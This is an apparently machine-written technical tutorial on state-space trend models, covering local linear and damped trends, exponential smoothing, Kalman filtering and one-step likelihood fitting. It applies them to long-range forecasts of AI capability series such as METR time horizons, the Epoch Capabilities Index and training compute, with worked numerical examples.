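# State-space trend models for long-range AI forecasts: one-step likelihood and multi-step fitting

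## AI trend series and the long-range forecasting question

A state-space trend model is a statistical model for extending a series of measurements into the future. It treats each measurement as a noisy reading of unobserved quantities, usually a level and a growth rate, which can both drift over time. Such models suit the problem facing forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who have dated measurements of what AI systems can do, or of how much computing went into them, and want to predict these values several years ahead. They often have only a few dozen data points, sometimes fewer. The main series are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates of training compute.

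### Three series

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a system can handle, where length means the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. The team timed people with relevant expertise on most of them, and generally took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task, recorded success or failure, and fitted a curve for each system:

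$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $p$ is the chance that the system completes it, $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$, the system's time horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, was 59 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system takes to do them. METR notes on its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

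Each system contributes one data point, at its release date. METR does not promise to measure every notable model, and its earlier estimates can change. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one GPT-4 version and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its starting point is that any single benchmark (a fixed test with a score) wears out. In data that Epoch AI published with the index, GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifier. By August 2025 GPT-5 was scoring 87% or more on the second test. Neither test alone could have tracked the whole climb. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,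 therefore joined many benchmarks into one scale with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They estimated all of these at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Overlap holds the scale together: when one model takes both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores show how far apart the tests lie. Only differences between $C$ and $D$ affect the scores, which leaves the scale without a natural zero, and its unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Each new score enters the same joint fit, and so the values of old models can shift slightly. Release dates do not enter the formula at all. The steady rise of the index over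 time is a finding and not something the method builds in.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some developers publish it, and Epoch estimates it for the others with methods documented in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One method multiplies hardware speed by training time. For example, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip for its image model iGPT-L. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumes that training ran at 30% of this peak, which gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Another method counts the operations that the model's architecture and data require. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can estimate compute from that of models with similar benchmark scores. Epoch's 90% confidence bands extend a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented estimates, 10 for the middle group and 31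 for the most speculative, which include GPT-4's. Trends usually follow "frontier" models, which Epoch AI defines as those in the top five by training compute when they came out.

### Log scales and doubling times

A quantity that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{h/d}$ over $h$ months. Its base-2 logarithm, plotted against time, is a straight line with a slope of $1/d$ doublings a month. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

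Logarithms also suit the errors, because trend models generally assume symmetric noise. If an estimate of compute could be ten times too high or ten times too low, its error band is symmetric on a log scale but lopsided on a linear one.

The Epoch index needs no log transform because it already behaves like a logarithm. $C_m$ appears in its formula exactly where $\log h$ appears in the time-horizon formula. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to log time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the frontier since September 2024 would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure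 guarantees that one more unit always means the same gain in real capability. An accurate forecast of the index can therefore still mislead about gains in real capability.

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons depends far more on the choice of dates than on uncertainty in human task times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could, however, shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With the January 2026 task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

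Doubling times of seven months and four months are therefore both readings of the same series. The table shows how much a quantity grows under each at increasing forecast horizons.

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.25 |
| 12 | 3.3× | 8× | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8× | 64× | 5.9 |
| 48 | 116× | 4,096× | 35 |

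METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow 116-fold in four years, to about 620 hours, or a little under four months of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 4,096-fold, to almost eleven years of work. Three months ahead, however, the two forecasts differ by only a quarter, which is small compared with the confidence interval, so the next release will provide little evidence about which rate is right.

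An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date much less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues worked through an example starting from 39 minutes, the time horizon of OpenAI's o1. Reaching one working month of 167 hours takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. The date would be 0.6 years later if the true starting level were half as high, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

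The choice of growth rate can also cause forecast errors quickly. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for signs of a faster recent trend (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very noisy, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

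### Errors near and far

The *forecast distance* $h$ is the number of periods ahead that a forecast is made. If a period is a quarter, a forecast four years ahead has $h = 16$. A *one-step error* is an observation minus the model's forecast of it from all earlier observations. A *multi-step error* is an observation minus a forecast of it made several periods earlier.

*In-sample fit*, how closely a model matches the data used to set its parameters, is weak evidence about the distant future. In the time horizon series, for example, an exponential and an S-shaped logistic curve can fit the points so far about equally well, because the early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, but only the logistic eventually flattens out. METR's staff decline to fit the logistic curve because the data show no slowdown yet, so tiny changes in the points would produce very different ceilings.

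A *rolling-origin test* is harder to pass. The forecaster hides all data after some date, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the hidden part and scores the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats. Ho and colleagues effectively ran one round. They extended the trend in frontier capability as of the start of September 2024 over the following year, and it fell slightly short of the models that were actually released. They chose that date as the worst case because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared just then. A test from one hand-picked date is weak evidence of how well a method forecasts in general.

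Short series make the full test hard to run. With 20 quarterly points and the first fit after the tenth, the test yields ten one-step errors but only three errors at eight quarters ahead, and those three cover largely the same stretch of history.

A model is *misspecified* when no parameter values would let it reproduce the process behind the data. A straight line through the Epoch index is probably misspecified, because Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year for the frontier since reasoning models appeared and at 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and no single slope fits both. Misspecification is a matter of degree, and a misspecified model may still forecast well. But collecting more data will not lead the forecaster to the true parameter values, because a misspecified model has none.

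### The next release and the distant one

To forecast with a state-space trend model, the forecaster must first choose its parameter values, such as how readily the growth rate may change. The standard method chooses the values that make each observation least surprising, given all the earlier ones. For a series of frontier AI models, this is close to tuning the trend model to predict the next release, but the forecaster then uses it to predict sixteen or twenty quarters past the last observation. An alternative is to tune the model on its errors at that longer horizon. The question is whether the standard method gives parameter values that are poorly suited to long-range forecasts.

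If the model is right, the same true parameter values are best for forecasting at every distance, because a forecast sixteen quarters ahead is the one-quarter mechanism run sixteen times. One-step errors are also the most plentiful kind, so it is natural to estimate the parameters from them.

Fitting to multi-step errors may improve long-range forecasts if the model is wrong. A wrong model has no true parameter values, and the values that best forecast next quarter may not be the best for four years out. Suppose that growth in the time horizon comes in bursts that fade after a year or so, while the model treats every change in growth as permanent. Following a burst closely improves the forecast for the next release, because the burst is still going, so fitting to one-step errors will make the model quick to react. Over 48 months, that quick reaction turns a passing burst into something like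 the difference between 116-fold and 4,096-fold growth. Fitting to long-range errors would penalise this and should produce a less reactive model. But a short series contains only a handful of such errors, and a few unusual quarters could push the parameters to values that are worse still.

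## State-space trend models and what each says about the far future

A state-space trend model has only a few parameters to set, most of them variances. The variances determine how much a surprise in the latest observation changes the forecasts for later years. If a new AI system does better than forecast, the forecast for four years out may barely move, rise by the size of the surprise, or rise by many times that.

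### Levels, slopes and noise

The smallest model of the family is the *local level model*, which has no growth rate. Let $y_t$ be the observation in period $t$ and $\mu_t$ the unobserved level:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$
$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\eta^2)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In the first equation, each measurement is the level plus noise that lasts for one period. The second equation makes the level a *random walk*, which starts each period where it ended the last one and then takes a random step. The best forecast for any future period is the current estimate of the level, so the model is not much use by itself for a quantity that doubles every few months. But its mathematics is easy to follow, and most of it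 carries over to the model forecasters use for growing series.

That is the *local linear trend model*, which adds a slope $b_t$:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$
$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \eta_t$$
$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad \zeta_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\zeta^2)$$

The level now rises by the slope each period, plus a random step, and the slope also takes random steps. On a base-2 log scale, the slope is the growth rate in doublings per period. The two random steps and the observation noise are independent of one another. *Unobserved Components Time Series Methodology*, the documentation for STAMP, a program that fits such models, defines the trend in this form. It also allows for seasonal and cyclical components, which the AI series do not obviously need.

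Each variance governs a different kind of shock. Suppose the data are half-yearly and measured in doublings, and one disturbance is a full doubling too high in one period. If it is the noise, $\varepsilon_t$, later values are unaffected. This could happen because an evaluation went unusually well, or because someone overestimated a model's training compute by a factor of two. If it is the level disturbance, $\eta_t$, every later value is one doubling higher, as when developers find a technique that gives a single gain and keep using it. After four years the quantity is still twice what it would have been. If it is the slope disturbance, $\zeta_t$, the series gains an extra doubling in every later period, so after four years it is eight doublings higher, a factor of 256.

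Noise, a level shock and a slope shock look the same when they first appear in the data, because each makes one observation one doubling too high. Only later observations can tell them apart. Until then, the variances determine how much of the surprise the forecaster attributes to each. The *slope variance* $\sigma_\zeta^2$ matters most for the far future because its contribution grows with the forecast horizon.

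### Setting variances to zero

Several familiar trend models are local linear trend models with some variances set to zero. The manual entry for *ucm*, a command in the Stata statistics package, gives the equations for each.

With $\sigma_\eta^2 = \sigma_\zeta^2 = 0$, the slope is a constant $b$ and the level rises by the same amount each period. The equations collapse to

$$y_t = \mu_0 + b\,t + \varepsilon_t$$

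which is a straight line plus noise. This is ordinary regression on time, and it is the model behind the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated for METR's time horizon. All departures from the line are temporary.

With $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = \sigma_\zeta^2 = 0$, there is no noise, so the level is the observation itself:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + \eta_t$$

This is a random walk with drift. Growth has a constant average, but every departure from that average permanently shifts the level. Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that the obvious estimate of the drift, the average period-to-period change, depends only on the first and last observations. The middle points cancel when the changes are summed, so the estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by $n-1$. The forecast then starts from the last observation, whereas a fitted line passes through the centre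 of the data and need not pass through the last observation.

With only $\sigma_\eta^2 = 0$, the level gets no shocks of its own and moves only because the slope does. This is the *smooth trend* model. Statisticians also call it an integrated random walk, since the level adds up a slope that is a random walk. Economists know it from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, with which they separate the trend in national output from the business cycle. In quarterly work they usually do not estimate the variances but set $\sigma_\zeta^2$ to 1/1600 of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which allows the growth rate to change only very slowly. If the noise variance is zero too, the model reduces to

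$$y_t - 2y_{t-1} + y_{t-2} = \zeta_{t-1}$$

and the best forecast is that the latest change will repeat in every future period.

| Model | Noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | Level variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ | Slope variance $\sigma_\zeta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus noise | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk with drift | 0 | positive | 0 |
| Local level with fixed slope | positive | positive | 0 |
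| Smooth trend | positive | 0 | positive |
| Smooth trend without noise | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Local linear trend | positive | positive | positive |

The *damped trend* model goes the other way and adds a parameter, $\phi$, between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \phi\, b_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad b_t = \phi\, b_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

In a damped trend model, the slope keeps only a fraction $\phi$ of its value each period. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives the local linear trend model, and setting $\phi = 0$ removes the slope and gives the local level model. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret $\phi$ as a measure of how persistent the trend is. On a log scale, damping implies that the quantity eventually stops growing, which is a strong assumption for an AI series. A milder variant lets the slope decay towards a long-run growth rate instead of zero. That would suit a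 series whose growth comes in bursts that fade.

### Six points, four years ahead

An invented series has six half-yearly observations, measured in doublings since the first: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7. The quantity doubled once every six months for a year and a half, then twice every six months for a year. The problem is to forecast its value eight half-years after the last observation.

To fit the straight line, we number the periods 1 to 6. The average period is 3.5 and the average value is 3. Least squares gives a slope of 24/17.5, or 1.371 doublings per period. Period 14 is 10.5 periods after the average, so the forecast is 3 + 10.5 × 1.371 = 17.4.

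For the random walk with drift, the drift is (7 − 0)/5 = 1.4, and the forecast is 7 + 8 × 1.4 = 18.2. This is higher than the line's forecast mainly because the random walk starts from the last data point, while the line's value in period 6 is 6.43, which is 0.57 lower. The random walk's slightly larger slope adds another 0.23 over eight periods.

For the smooth trend without noise, the last change was 2, and so the forecast is 7 + 8 × 2 = 23.

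The lowest and highest of these differ by 5.6 doublings, a factor of 48.5. For a time horizon that is now one hour, the line would give about 1,400 hours in four years, or around eight months of full-time work. The smooth trend would give about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

Smooth trend models with some noise fall in between. Fitting one to the six points means minimizing the sum of squared distances from the points to the trend plus a weighted sum of squared changes in the trend's slope. The ratio of slope variance to noise variance sets the weight.

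| Slope variance ÷ noise variance | Last level | Last slope | Forecast 8 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 7.00 | 2.00 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 6.83 | 1.84 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.54 | 1.50 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.44 | 1.39 | 17.5 |
| 0 (straight line) | 6.43 | 1.37 | 17.4 |

Changing a single ratio moves the forecast across almost the whole range, and most of the movement happens between 1 and 0.1. The estimated last level hardly matters because it varies by only about half a doubling over the whole table, while the last slope varies by 0.63 doublings per period and the forecast multiplies that by eight.

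A forecaster can get the same spread without a slope variance by choosing where the data begin. Nau warns that the drift estimate is very sensitive to how much history is used. Here, a random walk with drift fitted to only the last three points has a drift of 2 and also gives 23. Discarding old data because "the trend has changed" in effect allows one large slope disturbance at a date the forecaster chooses, and none afterwards.

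If a damped trend has a last slope of 2 and $\phi$ is 0.9, growth over the next eight periods is 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸) = 10.3, and the forecast is 17.3. This is close to the line's forecast only by coincidence, because the line keeps climbing after that and the damped trend flattens out at 25. With $\phi$ at 0.8 the forecast is 13.7. If the slope instead decays by a factor of 0.9 each period towards a long-run rate of 1, the pace of the first year and a half, the forecast is 20.1. The forecast can also depend on how the software applies damping. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, notes that one well-known version starts damping a period later than the standard method does. With $\phi$ at 0.9 and a last slope of 2, this would add 1.1 doublings at eight periods, though a program that fits $\phi$ to the data might choose a different value to compensate.

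### The link to exponential smoothing

Forecasters were making these forecasts well before anyone wrote down the models. Gardner traces exponential smoothing to Robert Brown, who devised it for the US Navy during the Second World War to track submarines. Charles Holt developed a version for series with trends in the 1950s. Their methods were rules for updating a forecast, with no statistical model.

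Simple exponential smoothing keeps an estimate of the level, $\ell_t$, and corrects it by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of each one-step error:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}$$

QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes how the economist John Muth started from this forecasting rule, which Milton Friedman had used, and looked for a problem that it solves optimally. The problem is forecasting a random walk observed through independent noise, which is the local level model.

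The reason takes a few lines. Let $P$ be the variance of the forecaster's error about the level just before a new observation arrives. The one-step error then mixes two things, the mistake about the level, with variance $P$, and the noise, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The best correction attributes to the level its share of the total:

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{P + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

After the correction, the remaining variance is $(1-\alpha)P$. Then the level takes its next random step, which adds $\sigma_\eta^2$. In the long run the gain and the loss balance, so that $P = (1-\alpha)P + \sigma_\eta^2$, or $\alpha P = \sigma_\eta^2$. Substituting for $P$ gives

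$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha} = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The smoothing weight $\alpha$ therefore depends only on the ratio of the two variances. It is 0.62 when they are equal and about 0.1 when the level variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. Stata's manual fits the local level model to 2,303 weeks of new claims for unemployment insurance in the United States and estimates a level variance of 116.6 and a noise variance of 124.3. Their ratio is 0.94, which implies a weight of 0.61, so about three fifths of each week's forecast error goes into the forecast for all later weeks.

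This equivalence holds in the long run. Early in a series, the forecaster knows little about the level, so the correct weight on each new observation is larger than $\alpha$. On the second observation it is at least one half, whatever the variances. The difference is negligible with thousands of weekly observations, but with fifteen or twenty points, a program that runs the full state-space calculation can arrive at a somewhat different last level from one that uses a constant $\alpha$ from the start.

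Holt's method adds an estimated slope, $\hat b_t$, with a weight of its own:

$$e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1} - \hat b_{t-1}$$
$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \hat b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$$
$$\hat b_t = \hat b_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

It stands in the same relation to the local linear trend model, as Proietti, in *Forecasting and Signal Extraction with Misspecified Models*, shows. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the one-step error. Proietti's formulas, in terms of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, become

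$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma_\eta^2 = (\alpha^2 + \alpha\beta - 2\beta)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma_\zeta^2 = \beta^2\sigma^2$$

The last formula is useful because it gives the slope weight $\beta$ as $\sigma_\zeta/\sigma$, the typical size of a change in the growth rate as a fraction of the typical one-step error. When $\beta$ is zero, the growth rate is constant. Because a variance cannot be negative, the middle formula limits $\beta$ to at most $\alpha^2/(2-\alpha)$, which is 1/6 when $\alpha$ is one half. At this limit, the level variance is zero and the model is a smooth trend. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the noise variance is also zero, and the method forecasts that the last change will repeat forever.

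Gardner complains of "an appalling variety of notation" in this literature, so readers who compare software output should check which slope weight each program reports. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, part of an online textbook on forecasting, writes Holt's method with a weight $\beta^*$ and defines $\beta = \alpha\beta^*$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a $\beta^*$ of 0.1 is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.05.

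The same textbook writes the models slightly differently, with a single random error $\varepsilon_t$ that enters the observation, the level and the slope with weights 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The forecasts are the same if the weights are the same, and the forecast variance is much easier to derive.

### The forecast and how fast it spreads

The point forecast comes from running the equations forward with all future errors set to zero. One period ahead it is $\ell_T + \hat b_T$, two periods ahead $\ell_T + 2\hat b_T$, and in general

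$$\hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T + h\,\hat b_T$$

This *forecast function* is a straight line in $h$ for every model in the table of special cases, including the ones with a wandering growth rate. A slope that follows a random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, so its best forecast is its present value. The slope variance affects the central forecast only through the estimate of the last slope. (For the damped trend, $\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h$ replaces $h$.)

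It affects the uncertainty directly. An error in some future period raises the level by $\alpha$ times its size and the slope by $\beta$ times its size. One period later the two together have moved the series by $\alpha + \beta$, two periods later by $\alpha + 2\beta$, and $j$ periods later by $\alpha + \beta j$. The errors are independent, so their variances add up. The observation $h$ periods ahead contains its own error in full and the traces of the $h-1$ errors before it:

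$$\text{Var}(y_{T+h}) = \sigma^2\Big[1 + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha + \beta j)^2\Big]$$

*Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of a 2008 textbook by Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder, also gives the sum in closed form:

$$\text{Var}(y_{T+h}) = \sigma^2\Big[1 + (h-1)\Big\{\alpha^2 + \alpha\beta h + \tfrac{1}{6}\beta^2 h(2h-1)\Big\}\Big]$$

If both weights are zero, the variance is $\sigma^2$ at every distance. If only $\beta$ is zero, the variance grows linearly with $h$, by $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ per period. For the random walk, this is the "square root of time" rule that Nau describes, so the standard deviation at four steps is twice that at one step. If $\beta$ is positive, however small, the last term grows with the cube of $h$ and eventually becomes much larger than the others.

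"Eventually" can be a long way off, and the table shows how the variance builds up, as a multiple of the one-step variance.

| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $h=1$ | $h=4$ | $h=8$ | $h=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus noise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local level with fixed slope | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Random walk with drift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Local linear trend | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
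| The same, damped with $\phi = 0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Smooth trend without noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 204 | 1,496 |

In the rows with $\alpha$ at 0.5, a slope weight of 0.05 makes no difference to the variance one step ahead, adds about a fifth to it four steps ahead, and nearly triples it sixteen steps ahead. The slope's part of an error's effect $j$ periods later, $\beta j$, overtakes the level's part, $\alpha$, after $\alpha/\beta$ periods, which is ten here. With quarterly data that is two and a half years, which is within the range for which people want AI forecasts but well past the distance at which a short series allows many checks. Damping eventually removes the cubic growth in variance. The effect of an old error levels off at $\alpha + \beta\phi/(1-\phi)$ instead of rising indefinitely, and the variance again grows in proportion to $h$.

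The quantity $\alpha + \beta j$ also determines how much a new observation moves the forecast. Suppose the invented series continues with a seventh point at 10. The smooth trend without noise had forecast 9, so the error is 1, and the forecast for period 14, seven periods ahead, rises by 1 + 7 = 8 doublings, from 23 to 31. The random walk with drift had forecast 8.4, so its error is 1.6. If the drift stays at 1.4, its forecast for period 14 rises by the same 1.6, and re-estimating the drift adds another 1.9, bringing the forecast to 21.7. Refitting the straight line raises its forecast for period 14 from 17.4 to 20.1.

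On the original six points, the three models' one-period errors are about the same size. The residuals around the straight line have a standard deviation of 0.52 doublings, and the random walk's steps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.55. The smooth trend's errors are the second differences of the data, 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a root mean square of 0.5. Six points therefore offer little reason to prefer one model. Eight periods ahead, however, the variance formula gives standard deviations of 0.52 doublings for the straight line, 1.55 for the random walk and 7.1 for the smooth trend. The smooth trend's 95% interval, about 9 to 37, contains the other two forecasts and is too wide to rule out much. The straight line's interval, about 16.4 to 18.4, excludes the upper part of the random walk's range and the smooth trend's central forecast.

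These intervals assume that the forecaster knows the parameters. When the slope of a straight line is estimated, the forecast variance grows with the horizon, because a small error in the slope produces a larger error further out. With the usual regression formula, the line's standard deviation at eight periods rises from 0.52 to 1.4 doublings. For the random walk, *Prediction intervals*, from the online textbook, gives the standard deviation with an estimated drift as $\sigma\sqrt{h(1+h/T)}$, where $T$ is the number of observations. With six observations, the standard deviation at eight periods rises from 1.55 to 2.4 doublings, or to 2.5 if $T$ is the five steps between them. Estimating the drift adds negligible variance when the series is long and the forecast is short. It adds more than the random walk's own variance when the forecast horizon is longer than the data, as in a four-year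 forecast from three years of data.

No formula of this kind includes uncertainty about the choice of model. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* lists this as a source of uncertainty alongside future errors and parameter estimates, and cites work by Hyndman that found it likely to be much larger than the error in the parameters. The same is true for the six-point series, where not knowing the slope of the line raises its standard deviation by about 0.9 doublings, while replacing the line with the smooth trend moves the central forecast by 5.6. A forecaster can reduce the problem by fitting a model that contains the others. The local linear trend model with damping includes nearly all of those discussed here, and Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, report that when a program fits the damped trend to data, the best parameters usually define one of its simpler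 special cases. But the forecaster must then choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\phi$ instead of a model, and the six-point series has only one change of pace from which to estimate the slope variance.

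## Fitting by one-step-ahead likelihood

The standard way to choose a trend model's variances is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the values that make the observed series most probable. In this setting, that probability is usually called the *one-step likelihood* because it is calculated from the model's one-step errors. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, computes those errors and their variances.

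### The Kalman filter

The filter processes a series one observation at a time, carrying forward an estimate of the unobserved quantities and the variance of the estimate's error. In the local level model, the only unobserved quantity is the level. Let $\ell_{t-1}$ be its estimate after the previous observation and $V_{t-1}$ the variance of that estimate's error.

The filter begins each period with a prediction. Its forecast of the new observation is the old estimate, $\ell_{t-1}$, and the level's latest random step raises the variance to

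$$P_t = V_{t-1} + \sigma_\eta^2$$

Next it compares the forecast with the observation. The one-step error and its variance are

$$e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}, \qquad F_t = P_t + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

Last, the filter corrects the estimate by a fraction $K_t$ of the error:

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{F_t}, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + K_t e_t, \qquad V_t = (1-K_t)P_t$$

This fraction is the *Kalman gain*. It converges to the constant weight $\alpha$ of simple exponential smoothing, at a speed that depends on the variances. If the level and noise variances are equal, the gain is 0.667 at the second observation, 0.625 at the third and 0.619 at the fourth, compared with a long-run value of 0.618. If the level variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, the gain is still 0.13 at the tenth observation, and its long-run value is 0.095.

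With a slope in the model, the filter tracks two estimates, $\ell_t$ and $\hat b_t$, along with the variance of each estimate's error and the covariance between the two errors. The filter uses this covariance to update its estimate of the unobserved slope. If the slope estimate is too low, the next level forecast will tend to be too low, so a positive forecast error is evidence that the slope is higher than estimated. The gain for the slope is the covariance between the predicted level and the slope, divided by $F_t$.

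Proietti and Luati (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models*, prove the general case in a few lines. Given past observations, the next state and the next observation are jointly normal. Conditioning on the new observation gives the correction step, and the gain is the regression coefficient of the state on that observation. They write the result in matrix form, so one set of equations covers every trend model discussed so far.

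### From errors to a likelihood

The joint probability density of a series is a product of conditional densities:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) \cdots p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

This is an identity and holds for any joint distribution. Estima's *State Space Models*, part of the manual for a statistics program, calls it the "standard time-series trick". Each factor is the density of one observation given all earlier ones, which is a one-step forecast distribution. If the disturbances are normal, that distribution is normal too, with the filter's forecast as its mean and $F_t$ as its variance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

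$$\log L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\left[\ln 2\pi + \ln F_t + \frac{e_t^2}{F_t}\right]$$

Statisticians call this the *prediction error decomposition*. Andrew Harvey's 1989 textbook made it the usual route to estimation in trend models.

Of the two terms that involve $F_t$, the last penalises errors that are large relative to the forecast variance, and the other penalises large variances. Without the penalty on variance, a model could make the error penalty arbitrarily small by forecasting a large enough variance. For a single error, the best variance is the square of that error. For an error of 1, the two terms together contribute −0.50 to the log-likelihood if the variance is 1, −0.82 if it is 4 and −1.31 if it is 0.25, so the overconfident forecast is penalised more than the vague one.

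One parameter drops out of the search. Write every variance in the model as a multiple of a common scale $\sigma^2$, so that $F_t = \sigma^2 f_t$. The multipliers $f_t$ then depend only on the ratios between the variances. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives the best scale for any given ratios:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \frac{e_t^2}{f_t}$$

where $m$ is the number of one-step errors. Putting this back into the likelihood gives

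$$\log L_{\max} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[m\ln 2\pi + m + m\ln\hat\sigma^2 + \sum_t \ln f_t\right]$$

For a smooth trend model with noise, this leaves only the ratio of slope variance to noise variance to search over. The random walk with drift and the smooth trend without noise each have a single variance, so they need no search and can be fitted by hand.

### Unknown starting values

The filter needs an estimate and a variance before the first observation arrives. A trending series has no long-run average to start from, so the standard solution is a *diffuse* start, which gives the initial level a variance $\kappa$ and lets $\kappa$ go to infinity. Proietti and Luati work this out for the local level model. The first gain is $\kappa/(\kappa + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, which tends to 1, so the first level estimate is simply the first observation. The second one-step error is $y_2 - y_1$, with the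 finite variance $\sigma_\eta^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and from there the filter runs normally. The first error has infinite variance and carries no information about the parameters, so it drops out of the sum.

If the slope is also unknown, the first two observations set the starting values, so a series of six points yields four usable errors and a series of twenty yields eighteen.

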